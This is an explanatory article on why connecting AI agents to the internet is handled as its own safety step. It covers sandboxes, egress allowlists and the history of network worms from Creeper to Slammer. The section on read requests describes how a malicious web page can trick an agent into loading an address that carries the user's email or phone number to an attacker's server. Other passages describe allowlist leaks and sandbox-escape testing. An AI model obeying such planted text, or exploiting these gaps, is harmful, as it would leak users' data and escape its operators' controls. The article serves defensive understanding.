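# Why connecting an AI system to the internet is treated as a separate safety step

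## What it means for an AI system to be connected

An AI system has live internet access when it can send requests to real outside systems and receive their responses. Developers and evaluators decide whether to allow that access separately from assessing how capable the system is. In October 2026, OpenAI took its frontier training offline and Anthropic took its internal evaluations offline. The reasons are that a connection lets in text written by strangers, lets data out, and lets the system obtain software, accounts or computing power that nobody gave it.

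### From text to action

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. Its developers train it on a very large body of writing, which produces a set of numbers, the model weights, that anyone with a copy can run. On its own, the model can only write text. It can write a command to download a file, but other software has to run the command. When that software also returns the result to the model so that it can write its next command, most people call the combination an agent. The programmer Simon Willison defines agents as language models "calling tools in a loop to achieve a goal". A tool is anything the surrounding software will do on request, such as running a program or opening a web page.

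So the connection is part of the software around the model, and the people who set up that software choose where the model's commands run and what they can reach. These commands usually run in a sandbox, a computing environment built so that programs inside it can reach only what its operators have allowed. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models with its own framework, Inspect. As UK AISI explains in *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, Inspect sits outside the sandbox and sends commands into it when the model asks for them. The commands come from the agent being tested, and the testers cannot predict which tools it will need or whether it will pursue goals they did not intend.

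Egress is traffic that leaves a system, and egress rules determine where it may go. An allowlist is a list of the only destinations a system may contact. Deny by default means that every connection is blocked unless someone has expressly permitted it.

An air gap is a stricter, physical form of isolation, in which no link of any kind joins the computer to an outside network. A sandbox can lack internet access without being air-gapped. One example is Hawk, a test platform from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. METR's *Sandbox Network Isolation* describes Hawk's tightest setting for a container (a sealed-off compartment on a shared computer), which cuts all the container's network traffic. Hawk's control software still reaches into the container through a separate management channel to run commands and to read and write files. The agent stays off the internet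 because of how the platform is configured, which people can get wrong.

### Degrees of connection

Suppose someone asks an agent to find out what a town council charges for a street-party permit and then fill in the application form.

Without a network connection, the agent has only what it learned in training and the files its operators left in the sandbox. It may recall a fee, but the amount may be outdated or wrong. It can draft answers for the form, but a person has to copy them over. It can change only the files in its own sandbox, and it affects nobody outside unless someone acts on the draft.

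An offline web adds stored pages. OpenAI sells a version of this in which, according to *Offline web search for ChatGPT workspaces*, ChatGPT uses only pages that OpenAI has already indexed or cached. The agent can read the council's fee as it stood when the page was last copied, though the result may not show when that was. It may also find a copy of the form, but it can't use it to apply, because the copy isn't connected to the council's server. On a simulated site, the agent could even press "submit", but the application would go to a mock database and the council would receive nothing. This setup mainly protects other people from the agent's actions. Text written by strangers can still affect the agent, because stored pages can contain malicious instructions.

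The next degree of connection is an allowlist with one or two services on it. Willison (2026), in *ChatGPT Containers can now run bash, pip/npm install packages, and download files*, found that code in ChatGPT's sandbox could make no outbound requests of its own that January, but could install Python and JavaScript packages. OpenAI had routed the installers through a proxy, an intermediary server that passes on approved traffic. With this access, the agent could install a package to read the council's fee table if someone had given it the file, but it still could not reach the council. It can read whatever the permitted service holds, and it can change something there only if the service accepts uploads. METR warns that even its tighter network settings do not stop data from being sent to an allowed host, such as an upload to a package index. Such an upload affects the service's operators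 and everyone who downloads from it.

Allowlists also permit more access than the name suggests. E2B, a company that provides sandboxes for AI agents, cautions that when many sites share hosting equipment, allowing one hostname can give access to others. The ready-made list in OpenAI's *Agent internet access*, a guide for its coding agent Codex, has about seventy domains, including those of Google, Microsoft and GitHub.

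With a tool that fetches live pages, the agent can read today's fee. The tool can retrieve the form but not submit it, so usually the only change at the council is a new line in the server's log. Even that line discloses a little information. Willison had ChatGPT's download tool fetch a file from a server whose logs he could read, and saw the request come from a Microsoft data centre with a label naming ChatGPT.

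A browser that can submit forms lets an agent affect other people without signing in to anything. For example, the agent could send the council an application for a street party, which a clerk then has to process. If the agent entered the wrong street, the clerk has to sort it out, and if the council allows only one party that weekend, another household may lose its place. An earlier version of OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* described a browser limited to public sites that needed no sign-in or payment, but its suggested tasks already included asking businesses for quotes through public forms.

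Letting an agent run code with open egress is a larger step than giving it a browser. A browser works through pages designed for people, more or less one at a time, whereas a script can contact any public machine as fast as the computer allows. The agent could write a program to submit the form, and a fault in the program's loop could file the same application a thousand times. The agent can also read everything public and any other data that poorly secured servers expose, and it can change anything those servers let an anonymous visitor change. This could affect people with no connection to the council. Open egress can also reduce oversight. METR notes that in several of Hawk's configurations, opening access to the whole internet removes the proxy and its request log.

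An agent given passwords or money can act as a particular person. It could sign in to the resident's council account, read earlier applications and pay the fee. This puts the account holder at risk, along with anyone who mistakes the agent's actions for the holder's.

Products do not follow these steps in strict order. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT signs in to your accounts now and stays signed in* reports that OpenAI added a sign-in form to its cloud browser on 25 August 2026, which allowed passwords to be used through a browser but not through freely written code. In the later version of OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, the user types the password into a form that the model cannot see, and ChatGPT is designed to ask before it confirms a booking or makes a payment. However, the agent can use the account until the signed-in session expires, so hiding the password helps prevent its theft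 but does much less to limit what the agent does once signed in.

### What a request to read can do

One way to try to let an agent read the web without writing to it is to restrict the methods its requests can use. Each web request has a method, such as GET to fetch a page or POST to submit data, for example from a form. OpenAI lets Codex users restrict the agent to GET and two related methods, HEAD and OPTIONS. Hawk's proxy generally applies the same restriction to the sites on its allowlist. METR cautions that this restriction doesn't limit what data a request can carry out in its address or headers, or what the receiving host does in response to a GET.

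An AI system can send data out just by opening a web address, because the address can have extra text on the end and the server receives all of it. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes an attacker writing a page that tricks a model into opening an address with, say, the user's email address added to the end. The attacker then reads the email address in the server's log. The agent in the permit example has the resident's name and telephone number because the form requires them. A page of street-party tips could induce the agent to load an image whose address includes both, which would send them to the image's server without the agent submitting a form.

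OpenAI notes that a list of trusted sites helps only partly, because many legitimate sites redirect visitors elsewhere. So it fetches an address automatically only if a separate crawler, with no access to conversations, has already found that address in public. Willison encountered a similar check when he had ChatGPT build an address and the download tool blocked it. A different tool let a short made-up query through, but a filter stopped a longer one. He thought the arrangement was probably safe, but wanted to see an experienced security researcher attack it.

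A read request can also trigger an action. In 2005 Google released Web Accelerator, a program that fetched linked pages in advance so they would load faster. Gruber (2005) quoted Jason Fried of the software firm 37signals, who complained that the program was in effect clicking every link on the page, including "delete this". It also skipped the "are you sure?" prompts, which ran as scripts in the page. eWeek reported that a few users of the firm's products had complained of deleted accounts, and 37signals began blocking the program.

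Strictly, the websites had departed from convention. Willison (2005), in *Fighting RFCs with RFCs*, contrasted the web standard's line that GET "SHOULD NOT" do anything except retrieve with another standards document's definition of "SHOULD NOT" as "not recommended". *Safe Methods*, Connected: Internet Encyclopedia's copy of an older version of the standard, already stated that nobody can ensure a server produces no side effects on a GET. Whoever built the site decides whether reading it is harmless, and the agent's operator usually has no way to know. If the council had put "withdraw this application" behind an ordinary link that needed no sign-in, an agent that could only fetch pages could withdraw somebody's application by following it.

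### Two opposite defaults

If no one specifies network settings, a sandbox on Hawk can reach only the other containers in the same test and the internal service that looks up their names. METR describes internet access as "something you opt into, not something you opt out of". At a stricter level, the settings for the whole batch of tests, rather than the individual task, determine which hosts are permitted. If those settings name no hosts, Hawk refuses any task that requests internet access.

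Every sandbox that E2B provides can reach the internet unless the customer switches access off or writes rules to restrict it. Most customers presumably want this, since code that cannot download its dependencies often will not run. OpenAI, however, keeps the internet off for Codex cloud tasks once the agent takes over, although the setup scripts that run beforehand have full access.

The two defaults matter most when someone makes a mistake. If a tester on Hawk forgets to grant access, any task that needs it fails, and the tester soon finds out. If an E2B customer forgets to remove access, everything still works, so the customer has little reason to check. An E2B customer can also remove restrictions by accident later, because updating a running sandbox's network rules replaces the old rules instead of adding to them. An empty update therefore clears every restriction set at the start. Hawk's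 default is safer for testing unknown behaviour, but it does not guarantee safety. METR acknowledges that Hawk does not yet probe for escapes before a run, and tells operators to check the final settings themselves before a sensitive run.

### Connection and capability

The safety frameworks that AI companies publish set capability thresholds, which differ from degrees of connection. A capability threshold is a level of ability, for instance at breaking into computer systems, and the company commits to having stronger safeguards in place once a model reaches it. Degrees of connection depend on what the model is attached to. The same model, with the same test scores, can run without a network in one product and with a signed-in browser in another. Web Accelerator had no meaningful intelligence, but it deleted people's accounts because it could send requests to them.

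UK AISI's sandboxing protocol similarly treats network access as a separate question. It classifies isolation along three axes: the tools a model may use, the protection of the host computer, and the network. Capability still affects isolation, because a more capable agent is more likely to find a way around its restrictions. AISI advises more secure sandboxes for more capable models and higher-stakes tests, and it increasingly runs evaluations that test whether an agent can escape.

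## Early network programs that got out of hand, 1971 to 1989

Google's Web Accelerator was a late example of a problem that dates from the 1970s, when engineers began running programs on networks and then struggling to stop them. Much of the trouble had two causes that don't arise on a single computer. A restarted machine can pick up the fault again from its neighbours, and the repair may have to travel over the same lines as the problem.

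### Creeper and Reaper

The ARPANET was the American research network from which the internet grew. In 1971 Bob Thomas, a programmer at the engineering firm Bolt Beranek and Newman (BBN), wrote a program for it called Creeper. He was under contract to develop a way for users' programs to move to another computer, perhaps one that was less busy or already held the data, and he wrote Creeper as a demonstration. *The "Worm" Programs* (Shoch and Hupp, 1982) describes how Creeper would start to print a file on one machine, stop, open a connection to a second machine, transfer itself there and start running again. Thomas's colleague Ray Tomlinson made a version that sometimes also copied itself.

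Creeper, often called the first computer virus, does not really belong among the programs that got out of hand, although it usually heads the list. According to Tomlinson in OSnews' *Interview with Ray Tomlinson on Creeper/Reaper* (2014), it could have visited at most 28 machines, because only 28 ARPANET sites ran the operating system it needed. The operators of those machines had given BBN permission to install the software that received travelling programs. The team ran Creeper a few times, mostly on its own computers. Tomlinson answered "No" when the interviewer asked whether it had ever caused unintended problems.

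Reaper was a second program, which moved through the network looking for copies of Creeper and logging them out. Tomlinson gave two reasons for writing it, and both could be true. He first said he wrote it because a bug could leave a copying program jumping from site to site forever. Later in the same interview, he said he wrote it purely for the satisfaction of having done it. Reaper does not seem to have led to any wider practice, and Tomlinson thought that moving programs around lost its appeal once it became simpler to buy another computer. He also noticed that Reaper could visit all 28 hosts only if the network stayed connected.

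### The worm at Xerox

John Shoch and Jon Hupp lost control of a program they ran at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center (PARC), where more than 100 Alto computers shared a local network and often sat idle at night. They wanted to use the idle machines as one large computer. Their "worm" was a single computation spread over several Altos, each running one segment. The segments sent one another regular status reports. If one stopped reporting, the others found an idle machine and copied the program onto it to replace the missing segment.

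The two researchers were careful about other people's machines. A segment could take over only a computer that reported itself idle, by requesting over the network that it restart with a program the segment supplied. The worms also had no disk driver, the software needed to write to a disk, so they could not damage a disk that a colleague had left in the drive.

One night Shoch and Hupp left a small worm running as a test, and the next morning they found that dozens of machines had crashed. If anyone restarted the usual memory test on one of these machines, the worm soon took it over and loaded its program, which then crashed. The worm was still short of a segment, so it went on to the next machine. Shoch and Hupp suspected that one copy of the program had been corrupted on its way across the network, but they never confirmed it. They could not tell which machines still held working segments,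 and some of the machines that might have held them were in locked rooms.

The researchers were able to stop the worm because they had vaguely worried about something like this beforehand and had built in an emergency shutdown. A separate control program sent every segment a special packet (a short network message) commanding it to stop, whatever else it was doing. All worm activity ceased, but the packet could not repair anything, and 100 machines around the building were still dead. Nobody could restart a crashed Alto through the network, so someone had to walk to each one.

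Afterwards the researchers changed the segments so that any segment that kept missing the others' reports would classify itself as faulty and shut down. They also wrote a "worm watcher", which monitored the network from outside, kept a log, and could shrink or stop any worm that grew past set limits. After the test period the worms ran without trouble, one of them for more than a month.

Shoch and Hupp also worked out how a worm that was working correctly could grow too large. Suppose a worm has two segments at opposite ends of a cable, and someone disconnects the repeater in the middle. Each segment loses contact with the other and, because it cannot detect whether the other has failed or is only unreachable, starts a replacement on another machine. Once someone reconnects the repeater, the network has two worms on four machines instead of one worm on two.

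The stop packet worked under favourable conditions. One laboratory ran the whole network, and the people who wanted to stop the program had written it.

### The ARPANET stoppage of 1980

On 27 October 1980 the ARPANET became unusable for several hours, and BBN, which ran the network, had no packet it could send to stop the problem. Traffic between sites passed through machines called Interface Message Processors (IMPs). Each IMP regularly sent the others an update listing its working neighbours and the delay on each line, which they used to choose good routes. An IMP forwarded each new update to all its neighbours and discarded old ones. A new update normally reached the whole network in about a tenth of a second.

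To distinguish new from old, each update carried a sequence number from 0 to 63, and after 63 the count started again at 0. "Later" therefore could not simply mean "larger". Rosen (1981), in *Vulnerabilities of Network Control Protocols*, gives the rule the IMPs used. Update *n* counted as later than update *m* if either

- *n* was larger than *m*, by 32 or less, or
- *n* was smaller than *m*, by more than 32.

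Under this rule, update 2 counts as later than update 60, which is correct if the count has just wrapped around.

That October, two neighbouring IMPs had hardware faults, and at least one of them was losing bits from its memory. Eric Rosen, a BBN engineer, concluded that a faulty machine had probably re-sent update 44 at least twice with bits missing. In binary, 44 is 101100. Losing one bit turns it into 101000, which is 40, and losing a second turns that into 001000, which is 8. By the rule, 44 was later than 40, and 40 was later than 8, by exactly 32. But 8 was also later than 44, because it was smaller by 36. Each update counted as newer than one of the others, so every IMP kept accepting them and passing them on. Handling them took up most of the IMPs' processing time and memory.

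These updates were only data, but they spread like a worm because IMPs were designed to copy them. Restarting a single IMP cleared the problem only until it rejoined the network and its neighbours sent the bad updates back. Within an hour, the engineers decided to patch every IMP to ignore updates from IMP 50, where the bad ones had originated and which was out of service anyway. Distributing the patch took several more hours because IMPs generally had no staff on site and BBN's control centre could control them only through the network that had failed. Under those conditions, a patch that normally went out in minutes could take three or four hours.

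BBN's hardware could check for missing bits, a safeguard against this sort of fault. The engineers had turned the check off because it gave too many false alarms, and each one halted the machine until somebody travelled to it.

As an immediate fix, BBN decided to change "32 or less" in the rule to "less than 32", so that 40 would no longer count as later than 8 and the loop could not form. Rosen did not expect this to prevent every related failure. He argued that each IMP needed an alarm that would detect when an important process was using too many resources, whatever the reason, and put the machine into a state where the control centre could reload it. The worm watcher at Xerox also measured a program's resource use, so both could respond to faults that nobody had foreseen.

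### The Christmas Tree program

In December 1987 a student in Clausthal-Zellerfeld, West Germany, wrote a program that drew a Christmas tree with a seasonal greeting. He said he had meant it for friends at his university. While it drew the tree, the program read two files that stored the addresses of the user's correspondents and sent a copy of itself to everyone listed. Virus Bulletin (1990) dates the first known case to 9 December. The program spread from the university to the European academic network EARN, and then to BITNET, its American counterpart. It reached VNet, IBM's private network, on 15 December and had brought it to a temporary standstill two days later.

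Each copy needed a person to run it, so the program was not strictly a worm, though *Merry christma* (Capek, Chess and colleagues, 2003) calls it one. People ran it because it came from someone they knew, with a message to enjoy themselves. Steve White, an IBM researcher, was among those who received it. Time reports that somebody at IBM eventually gave a warning over the loudspeakers, but too late to prevent the mail system from crashing.

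The response was mostly advice. Virus Bulletin wrote that the episode showed the need to teach network users to be wary of unfamiliar programs. That advice is sound, but a few recipients who forget it can be enough to restart the spread.

Some people asked whether the same thing could happen on the internet. On 21 December 1987, Ross Patterson answered that this particular program could not spread there. Few machines on the internet ran the IBM software it needed, and the internet had no suitable way to deliver an unsolicited file in a form ready to run and no equally good source of addresses to send copies to. He added that someone could write a similar program in another language. Frantz (1999) quoted the message years later in *Melissa won't be at the Mozilla.org party* and said he was having "an irony attack".

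### The Morris worm

Less than eleven months after Patterson's message, Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm that countered all three of Patterson's points. Eichin and Rochlis analysed it at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in *With Microscope and Tweezers* (1989). It ran on two widely used makes of computer, Sun workstations and Digital's VAX machines. A flaw in a common mail program let it send instructions that the receiving machine carried out. Spafford's *The Internet Worm Program* likewise describes flaws in standard utility programs of the Unix operating system. The worm found targets in files where machines and users listed other computers that they trusted or forwarded mail to. It also guessed weak passwords and, unlike the Christmas greeting, did not need anyone to run it.

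At his trial, Morris said he had designed the worm to put one copy of itself on each machine, and that a programming error had made it multiply out of control. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), a federal appeals court described his goal as showing how inadequate network security was. The code partly supports his account. Eichin and Rochlis found that the worm did not destroy data or leave anything behind to do so later, and that it almost never gained full control of a machine. But it disguised itself as an ordinary system program, removed traces of how it had started, and replaced its running process about every three minutes, which made it harder to catch. Morris clearly intended the worm to spread and stay hidden, even if he did not intend the overload.

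The error was in how the worm limited its own numbers. A new copy was supposed to check whether its machine already had one, in which case one of the two would quit. Morris worried that administrators would learn to fake a "yes" to keep the worm out, so, according to the appeals court, he had the program copy itself anyway on every seventh "yes". He knew that restarting a computer would kill the copies on it, but he badly underestimated how often copies would reach machines that already had one. If other infected machines try the same computer 70 times, a one-in-seven rule leaves about ten extra copies running there, and each of those then tries to infect other machines.

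Eichin and Rochlis also found several faults in the worm's check for existing copies. If a few copies arrived within seconds of each other, some of them failed the check and became immune to later ones. A copy that was set to quit did so only after gathering its full list of targets and trying a long series of passwords. On a slow machine the check could also time out, and the new copy then kept running. The extra copies slowed the machine further, so more checks timed out and more copies stayed. The worm might therefore have overloaded many computers even without the one-in-seven rule, although the rule made this much more likely.

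The worm was spreading on the evening of Wednesday 2 November 1988. Seeley's *A Tour of the Worm* describes administrators arriving at work the next day, which became known as Black Thursday, to find their networks heavily overloaded. New worm processes appeared faster than they could kill them. Restarting a computer helped for only a few minutes, until another machine reinfected it. Engineers had seen the same thing earlier at Xerox and on the ARPANET.

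Nobody knows how many computers the Morris worm reached. The usual figure is about 6,000, or a tenth of the internet. Virus Bulletin gave 6,200 in 1990, and eWeek's *Who Let The Worms Out?* (2001) repeated the 10 percent figure. Paul Graham, a friend of Morris's, wrote in his essay *The Submarine* (2005) that he was there when someone came up with the figure by guessing that the internet had about 60,000 computers and that the worm had infected a tenth of them.

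Orman (2003), in *The Morris Worm*, says more cautiously that the worm affected at least one computer in 20, which would be about 3,000. Reports from single sites don't settle the number. The chronology in *With Microscope and Tweezers* includes a message from Stanford saying that the worm had reached most of the Unix machines on campus, with a figure of about 2,500 beside it. Taken literally, that means at least 1,250 computers at one university, but the writer may have been giving only the size of the campus network. The evidence probably doesn't support an estimate more precise than "several thousand".

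### Cutting the connection, and cutting off the cure

Programmers around the country captured copies of the worm and analyzed them. By 5 a.m. Eastern time on Thursday, a group at the University of California, Berkeley, had worked out interim steps to halt the spread, including a preliminary repair for the mail program. Teams at Berkeley and MIT had turned the worm's code back into readable form by Friday morning. They sent out their findings by electronic mailing list. *Sun-Spots Digest, v7n4* (LeFebvre, 1988), dated 3 November, was devoted to the worm and carried several sets of fixes.

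Many sites did not receive the instructions for removing the worm in time. When administrators realised that the worm was arriving through the mail program, their first reaction was often to shut mail down. Eichin and Rochlis call this a serious mistake. The worm had other ways in, so a site without mail could still be infected but could no longer receive the instructions. Shutting down mail on major relays, which forwarded it to many other machines, delayed some critical messages by up to twenty hours. The network's public discussion groups could also carry the news, but some sites turned those off too.

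Morris ran into the same difficulty, and unlike Shoch and Hupp, he had not given his worm a stop command. According to the appeals court, once he saw what was happening, he and a friend at Harvard sent an anonymous message explaining how to kill the worm and prevent reinfection, but the network was so clogged that the message arrived too late to help.

During the 1988 worm outbreak, a site that disconnected completely was better off than one that shut off only its mail. Its clean machines stayed clean, and the worm could not return from outside once staff had removed it. Full disconnection would have worked well if sites had had another way to get the repair, such as by telephone, but most had no agreed number to call.

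### The trial and the response teams

A jury convicted Morris in January 1990 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, which made it a crime to break into federal computers and cause losses above $1,000. He faced up to five years in prison but received three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050. On appeal, Morris argued that the government had to prove he meant to cause the damage. The court ruled in 1991 that it was enough that he had intended to enter the computers without authorisation. After this ruling, someone who released a self-spreading program could not escape conviction by showing that it had spread further than planned. The court put the cost of dealing with the worm at anywhere from $200 to more than $53,000 per site.

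Within weeks, the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, responded to the worm by setting up the Computer Emergency Response Team at Carnegie Mellon University, later known as the CERT Coordination Center. In June 1989 the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, reported that the internet had no central point for dealing with security problems and recommended an interagency group to provide one. By April 1990, CERT had a 24-hour telephone line, so a site that had disconnected from the internet could ask for help without reconnecting. Virus Bulletin, which printed the number, complained that the British government still had nothing comparable.

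Two more worms soon spread on networks run by NASA and the US Department of Energy, which used Digital's networking system, DECnet. The Father Christmas worm of December 1988 was a prank that ran only one copy per machine and sent out a holiday message. The WANK worm (Worms Against Nuclear Killers) of October 1989 was more hostile. It changed passwords, replaced the login banner with a political slogan and made users believe that it was deleting their files. Both worms entered through default accounts whose details were widely known, which showed how much security depended on ordinary administrators. Digital responded with a new version of its software that let administrators purge default accounts.

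Virus Bulletin described a stopgap against the WANK worm. Each copy looked for a running process with a particular kind of name and quit if it found one, so an administrator could block the worm by starting a harmless process with such a name. Morris had written his one-in-seven rule to defeat this kind of defense. The rule made his worm harder to block, but it also caused people to notice the worm within hours.

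Response teams were slow to coordinate during the WANK outbreak. In 1990, several teams founded the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, which cites that experience as the reason it exists.

### What the worm did and did not start

Later writers have linked the Morris worm to earlier and later events on weaker evidence. *Happy birthday Morris worm* (McJones, 2019) suggests that Morris may have taken the idea and the word "worm" from the Xerox papers. This is possible because the papers had been public for years, but it is a guess made three decades later.

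A firewall is a barrier between an organisation's network and the outside that passes only approved traffic. AT&T already had a gateway of this kind between its internal network and the internet before the Morris worm of November 1988, which is often treated as the start of the firewall's history. Bill Cheswick of AT&T Bell Laboratories described the gateway's replacement in *The Design of a Secure Internet Gateway* (1990). It used two computers joined by a private link. The outer computer faced the internet, and Cheswick assumed that an attacker might take it over completely. The inner computer offered the outer one only a few closely guarded services, so that the company's network would remain protected even after such a takeover. The proxies in front of today's AI sandboxes do a similar job, mainly for outgoing traffic.

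Other organisations very likely decided they needed such a barrier because of the worm, but AT&T did not get the idea from it. Cheswick called AT&T's arrangement "a sort of crunchy shell around a soft, chewy center", and acknowledged that the company relied heavily on the gateway because the machines behind it were not especially secure.

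## How fast a program can spread, and how malware laboratories contained it

A gateway like AT&T's still has to let some traffic through. A public web server is useful only if strangers can connect to it, and in July 2001 a worm (a self-copying program) called Code Red spread through such connections. It used a flaw in Microsoft's web server software that Microsoft had released a fix for about three weeks earlier. Researchers measured in detail how quickly Code Red and Slammer, a much faster worm of 2003, spread across the internet. Some of the same researchers later ran captured malware (malicious software) in a laboratory, where they had to give it a connection without letting it attack anyone.

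### The growth equation

Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002), in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, fitted a short equation to Code Red's spread. Suppose the internet has *N* machines with the flaw, and the worm has already infected a share *a* of them. Each infected machine tries addresses at random. At the start, almost every vulnerable machine it finds is still clean, and *K* is the number it can infect per hour under those conditions. Later, a share *a* of the machines it finds already have the worm, so it makes only *K*(1 − *a*) new infections per hour. There are *N·a* infected machines doing this, so in a short time *dt* they add

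*N da* = (*N a*) · *K*(1 − *a*) *dt*

Dividing both sides by *N* and *dt* gives the growth equation:

*da/dt* = *K* · *a* · (1 − *a*)

Early in an outbreak *a* is close to zero, so 1 − *a* is close to 1 and the equation reduces to *da/dt* = *K·a*. The solution is *a* = *a*₀ · e^(*Kt*), where *a*₀ is the share infected at the start. That share has doubled once e^(*Kt*) equals 2, so the early doubling time is

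*t* = ln 2 / *K* ≈ 0.69 / *K*

As *a* rises, the factor (1 − *a*) slows the growth, and the curve flattens when few uninfected machines remain. Epidemiologists use the same equation for a disease that anyone can catch from anyone else.

For a worm that picks addresses at random, *K* depends on how many addresses each copy tries per hour and how many internet addresses belong to vulnerable machines. Such a worm can therefore spread faster if its code is faster or if more machines run the flawed software.

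### Code Red and Slammer

The first version of Code Red spread slowly because of a bug. Its random number generator started from the same value on every machine, so all the copies worked through the same lists of addresses and kept trying machines that were already infected. On 19 July a second version appeared, with the bug fixed and little else changed. *Code-Red*, by Moore, Shannon and Brown, reports that it infected more than 359,000 machines in under 14 hours. The worm then stopped at midnight, Universal Time, because its author had programmed it to.

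The Slammer worm appeared on 25 January 2003 and exploited a flaw in Microsoft's database software that could have been fixed with a patch released six months earlier. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) found that the worm reached more than 90 percent of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. The paper counted about 75,000 infected machines, and the true number was probably higher.

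Both worms tried addresses at random, but Code Red had to open a connection to each address and wait for an answer. Each infected machine managed about 11 attempts per second. Slammer fitted into a single packet of 404 bytes and needed no answer, so an infected machine could send copies as fast as its line would carry them. The average early on was about 4,000 per second. (An AI model that copied itself would have to move vastly more data than that.)

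The table shows how many doublings each worm needed to spread from one machine to the number that researchers counted. The calculation does not account for the slowdown in spread near the end.

| | Code Red | Slammer |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted *K* | 1.6 per hour | 7 per minute |
| Doubling time from ln 2 / *K* | 26 minutes | 5.9 seconds |
| Published doubling time | 37 minutes | 8.5 seconds |
| Machines counted | 359,000 | 75,000 |
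| Doublings from one machine | 18.5 | 16.2 |
| Time needed, from ln 2 / *K* | 8 hours | 1.6 minutes |
| Time needed, from the published figure | 11.4 hours | 2.3 minutes |

Both published doubling times are too long for the published values of *K* by a factor of about 1.44, which is 1 / ln 2. They look like values of 1 / *K*, the time in which the worm grows by a factor of 2.72 instead of 2, although the reports don't include the calculation.

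For Code Red, the shorter doubling time is almost certainly the better estimate. Under the equation, the worm spreads fastest when it has infected half the machines, at a rate of *N·K*/4. With 360,000 machines and a *K* of 1.6 per hour, that is 2,400 new infections per minute. A doubling time of 37 minutes would cap the rate at about 1,700, but Moore and colleagues recorded a peak of over 2,000.

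For Slammer, the error may be in *K* instead. If each copy tried 4,000 addresses per second, and 75,000 of the internet's 4.3 billion addresses were vulnerable, then *K* was about 4 per minute and the worm doubled roughly every ten seconds. This estimate is rough because 75,000 is a minimum and the same calculation for Code Red gives about twice the fitted rate. Slammer probably doubled every six to ten seconds, and differences within that range would not matter to anyone trying to respond.

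### How much time people had

When the first version of Code Red appeared, two engineers at the security firm eEye worked through the night to take it apart. This was fast work, like the overnight effort at Berkeley against the Morris worm in 1988. But if the number of machines infected by the second version doubled every 26 minutes, a nine-hour night allowed about 20 doublings, and the worm needed fewer than 19 to spread from one machine to all the machines it reached. Engineers who started work at the first infection would have finished at about the time the last of those machines was infected.

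People could not react fast enough to contain the Slammer worm. Many sites began blocking its traffic within an hour. This relieved the congestion, but *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) concluded that it did nothing to limit the spread, because even the earliest blocking began long after the worm had infected almost every machine it could. Slammer was also unusually easy to block, since it used a port (a numbered channel for one kind of traffic) that few important services needed. If it had used the port for ordinary web pages, blocking it might have done more harm than the worm. The article argues that defences against worms this fast have to be automatic.

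Fixing vulnerable machines in advance would have stopped both worms, but many owners were slow to do it even after a well-publicised outbreak. When Code Red began spreading again on 1 August, its *K* was about 0.7 per hour, down from the 1.8 that Staniford and colleagues had fitted to the first outbreak. Because the program was the same, they inferred that owners had fixed slightly more than half of the vulnerable machines in 11 days. The count of infected addresses suggests less progress, since it fell only from about 359,000 to about 275,000, or by less than a quarter. On either measure, well over 100,000 machines were still vulnerable.

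### Where the equation fails

The equation assumes that nobody repairs or disconnects a machine during the outbreak, that every copy of the worm spreads at the same constant rate, and that any machine can reach any other. None of these assumptions is quite true. Code Red fell behind the prediction near the top of its curve, partly because people were repairing and isolating machines and partly because the worm was programmed to stop. Zou, Gong and Towsley add in *Code Red Worm Propagation Modeling and Analysis* that the worm's own traffic slowed further infections by causing congestion and trouble for some routers.

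The effect was much stronger with Slammer. Its early growth fitted the equation extremely well, then levelled off abruptly because the copies were competing for bandwidth and some networks had failed under the load. It would have reached 90 percent of its targets in under three minutes if its growth had kept following the equation.

A worm can also spread faster than the equation predicts if it doesn't choose addresses at random. Code Red II, an unrelated worm that appeared in August 2001, aimed seven in every eight attempts at addresses close to its own. Neighbouring machines often run the same software, and once a copy had got past an organisation's firewall, it could spread quickly among the machines inside. Nimda, which appeared a month later, spread by at least five methods, including email, which many firewalls let through. Staniford and colleagues said that local targeting was much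 harder to model, so the equation is least useful for a worm already inside an organisation's network, which is the case that worries most organisations.

They also simulated faster worms. Among 300,000 vulnerable machines, a worm making 100 attempts per second instead of 10 infected nearly all of them in under an hour. Starting with a prepared list of 10,000 targets and dividing the search among the copies cut the time to about 15 minutes. They estimated that a worm with a nearly complete list could finish in less than 30 seconds. Some of the same researchers later called that a gross overestimate, in a paper quoted in Granneman's *The math behind Flash Worms*. In their simulation, a worm like Slammer reached 95 percent of a million machines in 510 milliseconds. Real networks might well have slowed it, but even if it had taken a hundred times as long, it would have needed less than a minute.

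### Damage nobody had programmed

Slammer had no destructive instructions, but it disabled data-entry terminals at the emergency call centre in Bellevue, Washington, and some of Bank of America's cash machines. Moore and colleagues attributed most of the disruption to infected machines inside the affected organisations, whose traffic filled the organisations' internet connections or crashed their network equipment. They recommended that critical networks limit how much shared capacity a few machines can use. Like the alarm Rosen wanted on the ARPANET, such a limit works whatever the cause of the overload.

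Welchia did similar damage in August 2003, although its author apparently meant it to help. Another worm, Blaster, was already spreading through a flaw in Windows. Welchia entered through the same flaw, deleted Blaster, downloaded and installed Microsoft's patch, and restarted the computer. It then searched for more machines by sending short test messages to large numbers of addresses, which clogged networks. It disrupted Air Canada's check-in systems and the internal network of the US Navy and Marine Corps, among others. The computers' owners had not agreed to any of this, and nobody had tested the patch on their machines or chosen a safe time to restart them.

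A year earlier, Staniford and colleagues had given a different reason for doubting that worms could fight worms. An attacker's worm can close the security hole it used, which shuts out any helpful program that needs the same hole. Blaster left its hole open, so Welchia could still get in. Welchia's author had programmed it to remove itself in 2004, but in early 2006 a research system still recorded 297 infections by a program that Symantec's antivirus software identified as Welchia.

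### Across an air gap

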